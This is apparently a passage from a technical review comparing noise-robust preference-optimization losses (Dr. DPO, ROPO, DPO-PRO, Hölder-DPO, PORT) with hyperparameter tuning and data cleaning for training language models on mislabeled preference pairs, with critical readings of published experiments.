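Maximizing the average probability amounts to taking a majority vote. Whether 74% or 55% of the recorded labels favor answer A, the average is highest when the policy is certain of A. Uniform flips at a rate below one half therefore can't change the outcome, and the trainer doesn't need to know ε. But the policy no longer learns how strong each preference is. In the earlier example of a 90% preference with one label in five reversed, DPO settles at 74%, while these losses push the policy toward 100%.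 A larger β' makes the policy less certain. At β' = 2, recorded shares of 60% and 74% lead to policy probabilities of 69% and 89%.

Siding with the majority does more harm when annotators disagree than when they make mistakes. If 55% of people want a short answer and 45% want a long one, a loss that gives suspect pairs less weight treats the second group's labels as mistakes. *ROPO* keeps some of the DPO loss partly because softer preferences might avoid discrimination against minorities.

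Pushing the policy toward certainty also makes suspect pairs easier to find. If 30% of labels are flipped and the true preference is 60%, DPO's target is 54%, so a correct label and a reversed one end up with nearly the same loss. *ROPO* proves that DPO's loss is guaranteed to rank two such labels correctly only if the policy is within 4 percentage points of its target, whereas ROPO's second term allows a gap of up to 50 points.

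The filter relies on this separation. ROPO alternates between training the policy and dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To keep their prompts, it has the policy generate three new answers to each one. It pairs each new answer with both original answers, marks the original as better in all six pairs, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data.

The experimenters tested the filter on the TL;DR summaries with a Llama 2 7B model, after flipping some of the labels. Of the fifth of pairs with the highest ROPO loss, 60% had flipped labels, compared with about 34% when pairs were ranked by DPO's loss. If the flip rate was 20%, the lower of the two rates in the main experiments, the filter removed 60% of the flipped pairs and 10% of the others. If it was 40%, DPO's ranking was worse than a random choice. Either way, about two in five of the pairs that ROPO discarded had their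 original label, though some of those labels may also have been wrong.

### DPO-PRO and graded labels

Dr. DPO and ROPO use the policy to estimate how doubtful each pair's label is. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which uses the annotation instead. Each pair needs a graded label q, the estimated probability that the first answer is better. This might be the share of annotators who chose that answer, the average result of repeated queries to a model judge, or a probability computed from reward-model scores.

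The method allows the true probability p to differ from q as long as (p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q). It trains on the value of p in that range that gives the current policy the highest loss, which is q plus or minus √(ρq(1 − q)), kept between 0 and 1. Suppose eight of ten judge queries favor the first answer and ρ is 0.1. If the policy also favors that answer, the target falls from 80% to 67%, while a target of 98% would fall only to 94%. Kim and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty on confidence to the DPO loss.

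Unlike Dr. DPO, DPO-PRO uses a worst case in the usual sense. If the policy favors the second answer in the example, the target rises to 93%, so disagreement between the policy and the label increases the pull toward the label. DPO-PRO lowers confidence on pairs with split votes, but it can't detect a label that is confidently wrong. With a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the permitted range has zero width and the loss is the same as DPO's. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε, but then every pair gets the same allowance for doubt.

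Kim and colleagues' noise experiments aren't easy to interpret. They mixed each graded label with its opposite rather than reversing individual labels, so at 30% noise a probability of 90% becomes 66%. On UltraFeedback, with a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 model and a reward model as judge, the best DPO-PRO setting won 27.8% of comparisons at that noise level, behind DPO at 28.2% and Dr. DPO at 29.1%, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level. At 60% noise, its best setting won 24.1%, against 21.8% for DPO. But at that level every graded label favors the worse answer, so a method can score higher just by learning less from the data.

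DPO-PRO did better on a task in which a Llama 3 8B model writes reward functions for a maternal health program that has to decide whom to call. At 30% noise it won 63.9% of comparisons, against 54.8% for Dr. DPO and 45.0% for DPO. But without noise it won only 35.3%. Noise shouldn't nearly double a method's win rate, so the result is weak evidence for any ranking of the three.

### Two successors

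Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, borrow a criterion from classical statistics. A loss is "redescending" if a data point's influence on the fitted model returns to zero as the point becomes more extreme. Their method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the KL divergence that underlies DPO with a measure less sensitive to outliers. The training loss is

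L = −(1 + γ) · average of σ(m)^γ + γ · average of σ(m)^(1+γ)

Its gradient weights each pair in proportion to σ(m)^γ · (1 − σ(m))². At the default γ = 2, its relative weights are the squares of Dr. DPO's in the table. A label with 25% probability gets 0.56 instead of 0.75, and one with 5% gets 0.04 instead of 0.19.

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that none of the earlier DPO variants they examined, including Dr. DPO, is redescending. But in Wu and colleagues' formula, Dr. DPO's gradient weight is proportional to σ(m)^(1/β') · (1 − σ(m)), which goes to zero as the label's probability does. Dr. DPO and Fujisawa and colleagues' method can therefore both ignore a label, but they differ in how sharply they discount it.

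Hölder-DPO can also estimate the share of flipped labels and then flag that many labels, starting with the least probable. The estimate depends on the assumption that a correct model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. That assumption is reasonable for clear-cut pairs but not for near-ties. If 60% of people truly prefer one answer, even a perfect model gives the reversed label a 40% probability.

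PORT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, applies weights to parts of answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a bad answer usually contains many unobjectionable ones. PORT ranks all the token probabilities in a batch and compares the two answers position by position. Where the rejected answer's token ranks far above the chosen answer's, it lowers the weight:

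w = 1.5 · e^(−0.3 · (rank of rejected token − rank of chosen token))

Ranks run from 0 to 1, so the weights stay between 1.1 and 2.0. Zhu and colleagues derive an ideal weight from each pair's flip probability and the size of each token's gradient, then substitute the rank gap because it takes less compute. The rank gap correlated only moderately with the ideal weight (0.45). One likely reason is that the tenth token of one answer may have nothing to do with the tenth token of the other. A constant weight of 1.5 would also have the same effect as raising DPO's β by half, so part of any gain over DPO may come from a higher effective β.

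### Results with added flips

The table gives win rates after the experimenters flipped labels uniformly at random. GPT models judged the answers, and the comparison answers differ between experiments, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Experiment | Flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: HH-RLHF, Pythia 2.8B | 40% | 49.0% | 53.5% | 61.7% | – |
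| *ROPO*: UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 40% | 82.7% | 83.2% | – | ROPO 87.7% |
| *ROPO*: TL;DR, Mistral 7B | 40% | 49.6% | 52.6% | – | ROPO 75.8% |
| Fujisawa and colleagues: OASST1, Ministral 8B | 40% | 58.0% | 57.4% | 60.6% | Hölder-DPO 63.1% |
| Fujisawa and colleagues: OASST1, NeMo 12B | 40% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 62.0% | Hölder-DPO 64.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues: AlpacaFarm, Llama 2 7B | 30% | 56.8% | 62.1% | 61.6% | PORT 67.6% |
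| Zhu and colleagues: AlpacaFarm, Qwen3 4B | 30% | 46.3% | 50.4% | 52.5% | PORT 53.6% |

Discounting beats DPO in every row, which is good evidence that it works on random flips. The size of the benefit is less certain. Wu and colleagues report a lead of almost 13 points for Dr. DPO, while the two other groups in the table that ran it found leads of 2 to 6 points. The 61.7% is also hard to explain, because the same method scored 56.7% with no flips, and random errors shouldn't improve a model.

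Wu and colleagues' preference accuracies follow a more plausible pattern. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO ordered 58.8% of held-out pairs correctly, rDPO 57.1% and DPO 55.2%. But most of Dr. DPO's lead over DPO existed before any labels were flipped, so it isn't resistance to the added errors. Between no flips and 40% flips, accuracy fell by 7.4 points for Dr. DPO, 8.4 for DPO and 7.3 for rDPO. Greater drift from the reference model doesn't explain that lead either, since Dr. DPO's KL divergence from the reference model was slightly lower than DPO's, 7.96 against 8.32.

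ROPO's 26-point lead on TL;DR is the largest in the table. However, ROPO also trains on new answers sampled from the policy, which DPO does not, and it led by 16 points on the same data with no added flips. *ROPO* tests the components separately only on UltraFeedback. There, with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, adding the filter raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new answers lowered it slightly to 87.7%. *ROPO* calls the filter the most effective part, but in this test the loss contributed about twice as much.

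Uniform flips are also the case for which rDPO's correction is exact, and Zhu and colleagues' runs show no consistent winner between rDPO and Dr. DPO. Discounting should have an advantage where error rates vary, but the evidence for that is weaker. In one test, Zhu and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF data with flips more common on near-ties, and measured the share of answers that a safety classifier accepted. With uniform flips at a nominal rate of 40%, the share was 48% for Dr. DPO and 38% for DPO. When the flips fell mainly on near-ties, Dr. DPO's share dropped to 44% and DPO's stayed at 38%. Discounting still helped, but reversed labels on near-ties are harder to detect because they are never very improbable.

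Giving suspect pairs less weight can fail when errors cluster by content. If most labels on a certain kind of pair are wrong, the policy learns the error first, so the correct labels look suspect and get less weight. Xu and colleagues included ROPO in their test with content-dependent flips. With 20% of labels flipped, a Mistral 7B model trained with ROPO won 54.3% of comparisons, against 45.8% with DPO, but on Llama 3.1 8B both methods won about 63%. With 40% flipped, ROPO trailed DPO on Llama, 50.3% to 56.1%, and led by only a point on Mistral.

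### Correct labels on difficult pairs

The main objection to discounting is that a policy can give a correct label a low probability too. Suppose an expert compares two answers to a coding question and prefers a plain function that works on an empty list to a tidy one that crashes. A policy that has learned to favor tidy code gives this label a low probability, so Dr. DPO and ROPO reduce the pair's weight as if the label were a mistake. Yet the policy could learn something from this pair that it can't learn from easier ones, which is why DPO gives such pairs extra weight.

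How often these methods discount or remove correct pairs depends on the data. About 40% of the pairs that ROPO's filter removed from the summary data had unflipped labels. Hölder-DPO was more accurate on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. At the default γ = 2, it flagged 24% of the pairs, and 93% of those were flipped, so it caught a little over half of the flipped labels and flagged only about 3% of the correct ones. At γ = 6, it caught 86% of the flipped labels but also flagged 11% of the correct ones. However, Fujisawa and colleagues had removed every pair with a score difference of 0.1 or less, so the test contained few near-ties, and a review's sentiment is easy to judge.

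In HH-RLHF data without added label flips, many of the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged had a prompt that a model should refuse and two answers that supplied the information anyway. An annotator has no good choice on such a pair, so an unexpected label isn't necessarily a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues provide similar evidence about PORT. They split 128 HH-RLHF pairs in half by how clearly the starting model separated the two answers. A reward model agreed with the label on 83% of the clear pairs and 59% of the unclear ones. Under DPO, the loss fell at about the same rate in both halves, while under PORT it fell much more slowly in the unclear half. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that PORT reduces the influence of noisy labels. But if the reward model is roughly right, more than half of the labels in the unclear half were correct, and PORT learned slowly from those too.

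In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty of preference pairs by training models on half of a dataset and computing the DPO loss on the other half. They repeated this with different splits until each pair had three scores from models that had never seen it. The same pairs were difficult from run to run. To test whether wrong labels explained the difficulty, they reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs and trained a Mistral 7B model on the result. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause.

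This test rules out less than it may seem to, because reversing a group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, the reversal would correct those and make the other 70% wrong. The data also came from Argilla's DPO mix, a set of about 7,000 pairs known for its quality, which probably contains few errors. The result suggests that most difficult pairs in a good dataset have correct labels, but that may not be true of a noisier one.

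Gao, Li and colleagues also found that dropping difficult pairs improved the models, even though most of those pairs were probably labeled correctly. Adding the difficult half of UltraFeedback to the easy half for training reduced the win rate by 9.4% across four models. If so, a filter that removes hard pairs along with mislabeled ones may do little harm, and some of the benefit attributed to removing noise may come from removing difficult pairs.

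Their explanation is that difficult pairs exceed what a small model can learn. Qwen 2.5 models trained on the Argilla data did best with the easiest 64% of pairs at 3 billion parameters and the easiest 81% at 14 billion. These figures are rough, because they are the peaks of curves fitted to a reward model's scores, for one model family and one small dataset. By this measure, dropping a fifth of the pairs, as ROPO does, would suit the 14-billion-parameter model. A much larger model might learn from most of the pairs in that fifth, and *ROPO* acknowledges that a preset ratio can discard too much. A soft discount lets a pair regain weight during training. Dr. DPO gives a label at 5% probability about a fifth of the weight of an undecided pair, but if the policy learns enough from related pairs to raise that probability to 25%, the weight rises to three quarters.

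## The case that tuned regularization is enough

Noise-aware losses add settings such as ε, β' and α to DPO, whose β, learning rate and training length already control how closely the policy follows the preference labels. A developer who tunes those existing settings well may not need a new loss.

The argument rests on three premises. The first is that randomly flipped labels mainly shrink the policy's margins, and changing β can widen them again. The second is that the remaining harm comes from memorizing wrong labels, which ordinary regularization (any limit on how closely a model fits its training data) already reduces. The third is that noise-aware losses help only because they widen the margins or reduce memorization.

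### Stretching the margins with β

Suppose that the true preference on a pair corresponds to a scaled margin M, so that a share σ(M) of careful readers prefer the better answer. Uniform flips change that share to

q = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(M)

and DPO, given enough labels, settles at the margin m = log[ q / (1 − q) ]. For a near-tie, σ(M) is close to 1/2 + M/4. Substituting this gives q ≈ 1/2 + (1 − 2ε) · M/4, and therefore m ≈ (1 − 2ε) · M. Flips multiply the margins of near-ties by a constant, which is 0.6 at ε = 0.2.

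The margin m is β times the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so the gap is m/β. If m shrinks by a constant factor, shrinking β by the same factor restores the gap and gives the same policy as clean labels would. At ε = 0.2, a developer who would use β = 0.1 on clean labels should therefore use 0.06. But the factor isn't constant for clear-cut pairs.

| True margin | True preference | Recorded share (ε = 0.2) | Margin DPO learns | β that restores the gap |
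|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 | 0.033 |

At β = 0.06, a pair with a true margin of 1 gets a gap of 9.5, close to the 10 it would have with clean labels. But a pair with a true margin of 4 gets a gap of 22 instead of 40. Lowering β to 0.033 corrects the gap for the pair with a margin of 4 but makes the gap for a near-tie almost 80% too large.

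How much this matters depends on β. A gap of 22 means training has multiplied the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e²², or about 3.6 billion. Unless the reference model overwhelmingly favored the worse answer, the policy will hardly ever produce it, and a gap of 40 can't improve much on that. At β = 0.5, flips reduce the odds multiplier for a pair with a true margin of 1 from 7.4 to 3.1, which could well affect the policy's answers. So at β = 0.1 or less, shrunken margins probably account for little of the damage from flips, and the mismatch on clear-cut pairs is a weak objection to retuning. However, real training runs often stop well short of these limits.

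One response to the mismatch is to give each pair its own β. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two methods of this kind. β-DPO adjusts β to the quality of the preference pairs and filters out outliers, and ε-DPO (whose ε is not a flip rate) adjusts β for each sample. Matching the table exactly would require knowing each pair's true margin, which training is supposed to estimate.

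Flipped labels also slow training. At the first step every label has a weight of one half, so correct and reversed labels partly cancel, and the average update toward better answers shrinks by the same factor of 1 − 2ε. Wu and colleagues observed this on film reviews, where the policy moved away from the reference model more slowly when 10% or 30% of labels were flipped. A higher learning rate or a longer run can compensate for the slowdown. When experimenters train every method for the same number of steps, some of DPO's apparent weakness under noise may be undertraining.

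### When wrong labels call for a higher β

The derivation assumes that the policy fits the average of many labels. If the policy memorizes individual labels instead, a higher β limits the damage from wrong ones. A policy that fits a wrong label with 97% confidence has a margin of 3.5, which corresponds to a gap of 35 at β = 0.1 but only 7 at β = 0.5. A developer would therefore lower β to correct for shrunken margins but raise it to limit memorized errors. Which effect is larger depends on how much the pairs have in common and how often training repeats them, so a developer can't determine from theory alone whether to raise or lower β.

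Early stopping avoids part of this dilemma. A short run keeps the policy near the reference model, much as a high β does, and can end before the policy memorizes many wrong labels. In Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review experiment, DPO trained with 40% of the preference labels flipped scored best after 200 of 1,000 steps.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026), which proposes merging the models from successive rounds of DPO, reports a similar decline over rounds. A Llama 3.2 3B model's win rate rose from 58.2% to 63.9% with clean labels, but with 70% of labels flipped, it fell from 49.2% after the first round to 42.8% after the third. Stopping after one round would have avoided the fall. But when most labels are wrong, more training on them should do more harm, so this result is weak evidence about flip rates below one half.

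Developers also need to know when to stop training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that early stopping isn't an option, because nobody can monitor the win rate during training and the DPO loss on held-out pairs is a poor substitute. In its runs, higher held-out losses went with better win rates. This is a good objection to using held-out loss to decide when to stop, but a developer can also save checkpoints and have a model judge compare their answers.

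Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, evaluated checkpoints in this way for Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings already correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. They agree that held-out loss is unreliable, because the settings with the lowest loss were, on average, about halfway between the best and the worst on their benchmarks.

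### Which losses are regularizers

cDPO's extra term, ε · m, is a charge on every unit of margin. DPO-PRO's penalty on confidence has a similar form. Kim and colleagues measure confidence by the difference between a pair's loss under one label and its loss under the opposite label, which is just the size of the margin. For a graded label q, the penalty is

√( ρ · q(1 − q) ) · |m|

as long as the shifted target stays between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.16 for an even split of votes, 0.13 for an 80% majority and 0.04 for a 98% majority. The penalty applies to a margin in either direction, so for a nearly even pair the best margin is exactly zero. At ρ = 0.1, this covers every graded label between 35% and 65%. The lasso, a common regularizer in statistics, sets weak effects to zero in the same way.

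The cDPO and DPO-PRO penalties both discourage large margins without identifying which labels are wrong. Tuning β or stopping early can also discourage large margins, though not in quite the same way. cDPO stops every memorized pair at the same margin, whereas early stopping leaves easy pairs with larger margins than hard ones. DPO-PRO also uses how the votes split, which is information that β can't supply. At least for cDPO, the argument that tuning could replace the loss is convincing in theory.

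The argument doesn't extend to losses that discount suspect pairs. When the policy contradicts a recorded label by a log-ratio gap of 30, DPO at β = 0.1 gives that label 1.9 times the weight of a label on which the policy is undecided. Lowering β to 0.01 makes the weights almost equal, at 1.15 times, but no value of β brings the ratio below 1. Dr. DPO at its default setting brings it to about 0.2.

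rDPO is a stranger case. It rewards larger margins, so it is the opposite of a regularizer, yet tuned DPO should be able to imitate it in some conditions. At ε = 0.4, rDPO weights all labels almost equally. So does DPO at a very low β, as long as the margins stay small, and a higher learning rate can compensate for its smaller gradients. On this reasoning, a low β and a short run should recover much of rDPO's gain on film reviews.

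### What happened when researchers changed β

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained a GPT-2 large model to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, and compared the reward that the policy earned at each distance from the reference model under different values of β. Even with a lower β, DPO did not perform as well as it had with clean labels. This is direct evidence against the idea that tuning β can undo the effect of random flips.

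However, matching clean-label performance is a demanding test, and a developer mainly wants to know whether tuned DPO can match a noise-aware loss. Wu and colleagues report that Dr. DPO had higher preference accuracy than DPO on Anthropic's HH data at every β they tested, with and without added label flips. This supports their method better than a comparison at one β would, but they measured win rates on HH with added flips only at β = 0.1.

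Their appendix also shows how much β can affect the win rate. On HH labels as collected, raising β from 0.1 to 0.15 increased DPO's win rate from 54.4% to 55.4%. Dr. DPO reached 56.7% at β = 0.1. Tuning β helped far more in versions of DPO that replace the KL divergence with another measure of drift. One rose from 41.2% at β = 0.1 to 58.5% at β = 0.000001, which put it ahead of Dr. DPO without any change aimed at label errors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tuning β helps, but call it "time-consuming and impractical for regular use".

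A low β can also be best for reasons unrelated to labels. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the preference pairs unchanged and mixed poor answers into the data used to fine-tune the reference model. The best β fell as the share of poor answers rose, presumably because a lower β lets the policy move further from a bad starting point. A developer who finds that a low β works well therefore can't conclude that it is compensating for flipped labels.

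Gao and colleagues tested stronger regularization in their summarization and dialogue experiments with added errors. They raised β above 0.5 and the dropout rate above 0.1. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorize individual examples. A higher β generally failed to offset the errors, and on summaries it made the results worse for two of the three kinds of error. A higher dropout rate did significant harm.

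These results count against the view that regularization can prevent most of the damage. But Gao and colleagues tested only β values of 0.5 and above, at least five times the common default of 0.1. If shrunken margins were the main problem, they should have tried lower values. Their datasets were also large, with about 93,000 and 160,000 training entries, so a 770-million-parameter model may not have memorized many individual labels.

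*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) reports an experiment in which a higher β helped. The researchers took arithmetic questions that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model always solved and had the same model rank its correct solutions. Its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.15 with those of a stronger judge, so many of the resulting preference labels were close to arbitrary. They then trained the model on these preference pairs with DPO and tested it on harder questions, 10.6% of which it had solved on a single attempt before this training.

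| β | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved on one attempt | 5.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% | 12.8% | 13.6% |

At the usual β of 0.1, DPO training halved the model's accuracy, while at β = 5 it improved accuracy slightly. Hiss and colleagues think noisy labels probably explain this. The learning rate may also have contributed. It stayed at 0.000005 throughout the sweep, which is high for DPO, and a high β can compensate for training that is too aggressive. Even the best setting fell short of the 14.6% that the model reached by imitating its own correct solutions. When labels carry so little information, a high β may help mainly by limiting what the policy learns from them.

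### Tuned DPO against tuned cDPO

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, compared DPO with cDPO, a noise-aware loss, and tuned β for both. They trained Zephyr-7B, a chat model, on the GAIR dataset after reversing a share of its labels. The dataset has about 5,240 chatbot conversations, labeled both by people and by GPT-4 Turbo. They scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, and averaged each score over four runs.

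Devanathan and colleagues compared DPO and cDPO on human labels with 5% of them flipped. At the default β of 0.1, DPO scored 6.759 and cDPO scored 6.559. They then tried 11 values of β between 0.001 and 0.9 for each loss, and the best scores were 7.078 for DPO and 7.063 for cDPO. Tuning improved DPO by 0.32 and cDPO by 0.50, which removed nearly all of the difference between them. The remaining 0.015 on a ten-point scale is a tie, although they write that DPO still surpasses cDPO. If this held more widely, a developer with a limited budget would do better to tune β than to change the loss.

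The tie between cDPO and tuned DPO may not show that tuned regularization is enough. Flipping 5% of the labels lowered tuned DPO's score by only 0.106, so cDPO had little damage to repair. cDPO should also be the easiest loss to replace with tuning, because it only restrains the margin. The tie is not evidence about how Dr. DPO or ROPO would compare with tuned DPO.

A more serious problem appears in the scores at higher flip rates, which all use the default β. The GAIR columns use GPT-4 Turbo's labels. UltraFeedback is a larger dataset, with about 61,000 prompts.

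| Labels flipped | GAIR, DPO | GAIR, cDPO | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.994 | 6.994 | 7.225 | 7.225 |
| 5% | 6.956 | 6.733 | 6.872 | 6.484 |
| 50% | 7.081 | 6.372 | 6.403 | 6.325 |
| 75% | 6.984 | 5.456 | 5.928 | 5.797 |

On GAIR, DPO's score barely changed when three quarters of the labels were wrong, and it stayed above the 6.753 that Zephyr-7B scored before this training. If reversing most of the labels does no harm, the experiment can hardly show whether a loss protects against a few wrong ones. The benchmark can detect some differences, since cDPO's score fell by 1.5 points, and it is unclear why DPO's did not. At these settings, DPO may have learned very little from which answer was labeled better.

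On UltraFeedback, DPO's score fell steadily as flips increased, but it stayed ahead of cDPO at every noise level. Devanathan and colleagues left β at its default there because each run cost $140 to $190, and tuned it only on the dataset where flips hardly mattered. The study is therefore good evidence that cDPO does not improve on DPO at a default β, but only weak evidence that tuning makes DPO resistant to noise.

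The best β for DPO on human labels with no added flips was 0.00625, a sixteenth of the default. The training loss ended at 0.031 with the default β and 0.219 with the tuned one. These losses correspond to typical margins of about 3.5 and 1.4, and so to log-ratio gaps of roughly 35 and 225. The tuned policy fit its labels less tightly but moved much further from the reference model, and it scored 7.184 instead of 6.722. Devanathan and colleagues credit the lower β with reducing overfitting. That may be right, but if so, keeping a policy close to its reference model and stopping it from memorizing labels are different goals, and one value of β can't always serve both.

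### How much tuning can change a result

The best β varies enormously between experiments.

| Experiment | β values | Best β |
|---|---|---|
| Hiss and colleagues: self-judged arithmetic | 0.1 to 5 | 5 |
| Wu and colleagues: HH, labels as collected | 0.1 and 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Devanathan and colleagues: GAIR, human labels | 0.001 to 0.9 | 0.00625 |
| Mahadik and colleagues: Dolci-Instruct, labels as collected | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.01 |

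The table shows that running every method at one conventional β, as Wu and colleagues did on HH with 0.1 and Kim and colleagues did with 0.25, may favor one loss over another. It doesn't show how label quality affects β, because the models, tasks and learning rates also differ.

Mahadik and colleagues measured how much tuning matters by varying β and the learning rate together and rating the resulting models on the Elo scale, where a difference in rating corresponds to a chance of winning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, which means the best would beat the worst 84.5% of the time. The worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. By comparison, in Fujisawa and colleagues' experiment with 40% of labels flipped, Hölder-DPO raised the win rate from 58% to 63%, a gain of about 37 Elo points.

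This comparison exaggerates the role of tuning, since a competent developer would rarely choose the worst settings on the grid. But a developer could do so by reusing settings tuned on another dataset. The best settings for Dolci-Instruct, the main dataset in the study, were the worst of the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Mahadik and colleagues tested no noise-aware losses, did not add flipped labels and trained only once with each setting. Their results show that tuning can produce differences as large as those in the noise-aware papers, but they don't show that tuning caused the differences in those papers.

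Few comparisons under label noise tune both methods carefully, even in 2026. *PLC-DPO* (2026) proposes a loss that corrects labels during training and tests it with 24 settings on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. All 24 beat DPO, with win rates from 52.9% to 64.4%, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular setting. But each was compared with the same DPO baseline. The average win rate of 59.3% corresponds to a lead of about 65 Elo points, and a better-tuned baseline might have closed that gap.

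*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) tunes two robust versions of DPO on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with label errors concentrated on near-ties. Unlike Dr. DPO, both versions give more weight to pairs with a high loss. They worked best at mild settings, and at stronger settings the model ranked answers less well even when the labels were clean. The useful settings therefore kept both losses close to ordinary DPO. The small model is a drawback, because Mahadik and colleagues found that settings that did well at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters tended to do badly at 4 billion and above.

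*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that a loss has to model label errors. Its method, GAPO, weakens the updates from pairs whose margins are fragile under small changes to the policy, without estimating which labels are wrong. It ranked test pairs more accurately than dedicated noise-robust losses did, across several flip rates and kinds of error. When flips depended on answer length and affected at least 20% of the labels, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO. But GAPO is itself a new way of weighting pairs, so its success doesn't show that tuning DPO would have worked as well.

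## The case for cleaning the data instead

Noise-aware losses and careful tuning both leave the bad pairs in the training data. A developer can instead remove those pairs, correct their labels or replace them before training starts. Cleaning can use information that isn't available to the loss, such as labels from a larger model or a second human review. It can also handle pairs that a flip rate can't describe because neither label is worth learning from, such as those where the prompt is only "hello" or both answers help with something the model should refuse.

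### Removing a pair or reversing its label

The most common procedure uses another model as a judge to score both answers in each pair. The developer flags pairs in which the rejected answer scores higher, then either removes them or reverses their labels.

Reversing the labels that the judge disagrees with keeps every pair, but it replaces all the original labels with the judge's verdicts, since the two already match everywhere else. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, then 20% of the labels are wrong after reversal, twice as many as before. Removing the pairs where they disagree keeps 74% of the data, and only 2.7% of the remaining labels are wrong. Removal therefore lowers the error rate even if the judge is less accurate than the annotators, as long as it does better than chance and its errors are independent of theirs.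 However, 69% of the removed pairs had correct labels.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets with labels as collected. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset, then scored the models' answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. One method used GPT-4o as the judge. Another used a committee of six public reward models and flagged a pair when more than half preferred the rejected answer. The table shows average rewards, which are comparable only within a column.

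| Training data | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, flagged pairs removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flagged labels reversed | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Committee, flagged pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee, flagged labels reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

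Removing flagged pairs beat reversing their labels in all eight comparisons, as the calculation suggests it should when the judge is no better than the labels. Yeh and Li also point out that reversing a label doesn't fix a poor prompt. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data.

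The committee also did better than GPT-4o when the developer removed the flagged pairs. Six judges who are each right 80% of the time and err independently would, by majority vote, flag 90% of wrong labels and fewer than 2% of correct ones. Public reward models often learn from the same data, so their errors overlap and the real figures are surely worse. Yeh and Li instead argue that a committee splits its votes on pairs with two harmful answers and so tends to remove them, whereas a single judge keeps about half. But six random votes go against the label by a majority only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than a single judge would.

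One result raises doubts about how stable these scores are. When Yeh and Li removed only the pairs that all six reward models voted against, the PKU-SafeRLHF score halved to 3.27, but removing a larger set that included those pairs had raised it to 8.48. This is hard to explain, and variation between training runs may be larger than many of the differences in the table.

Removing the pairs flagged by the committee raised the average reward in 15 of 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, including every combination with HH or PKU-SafeRLHF. But Pan and colleagues' error-detection tool flagged only 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, so much of the gain there probably comes from removing unhelpful pairs rather than wrong labels.

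Relabeling can still work if the new labels are better than the old ones. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compared human labels with its own alignment scores on about 5,200 pairs, and the two agreed on 68%. Where they disagreed, training on the score-based labels gave better results than training on the human ones. The scores may have been more accurate on those pairs, or the evaluation may have favored the same qualities as the scores.

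### Filtering by confidence

A filter can also remove pairs whose answers are too close in quality to rank reliably, regardless of which one the label prefers. Gao and colleagues tested this in their experiment with added label errors, in which a large reward model defined the correct preferences. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the gap between the model's scores for the two answers into a confidence, and kept only pairs above a threshold. They didn't replace the removed pairs, so a stricter threshold left less data. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the pairs.

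That threshold consistently improved win rates on summaries and dialogue when the errors came from near-ties decided by chance or from inaccurate scoring. It didn't help against uniform flips. At a threshold of 0.99, so little data remained that performance fell for every kind of error.

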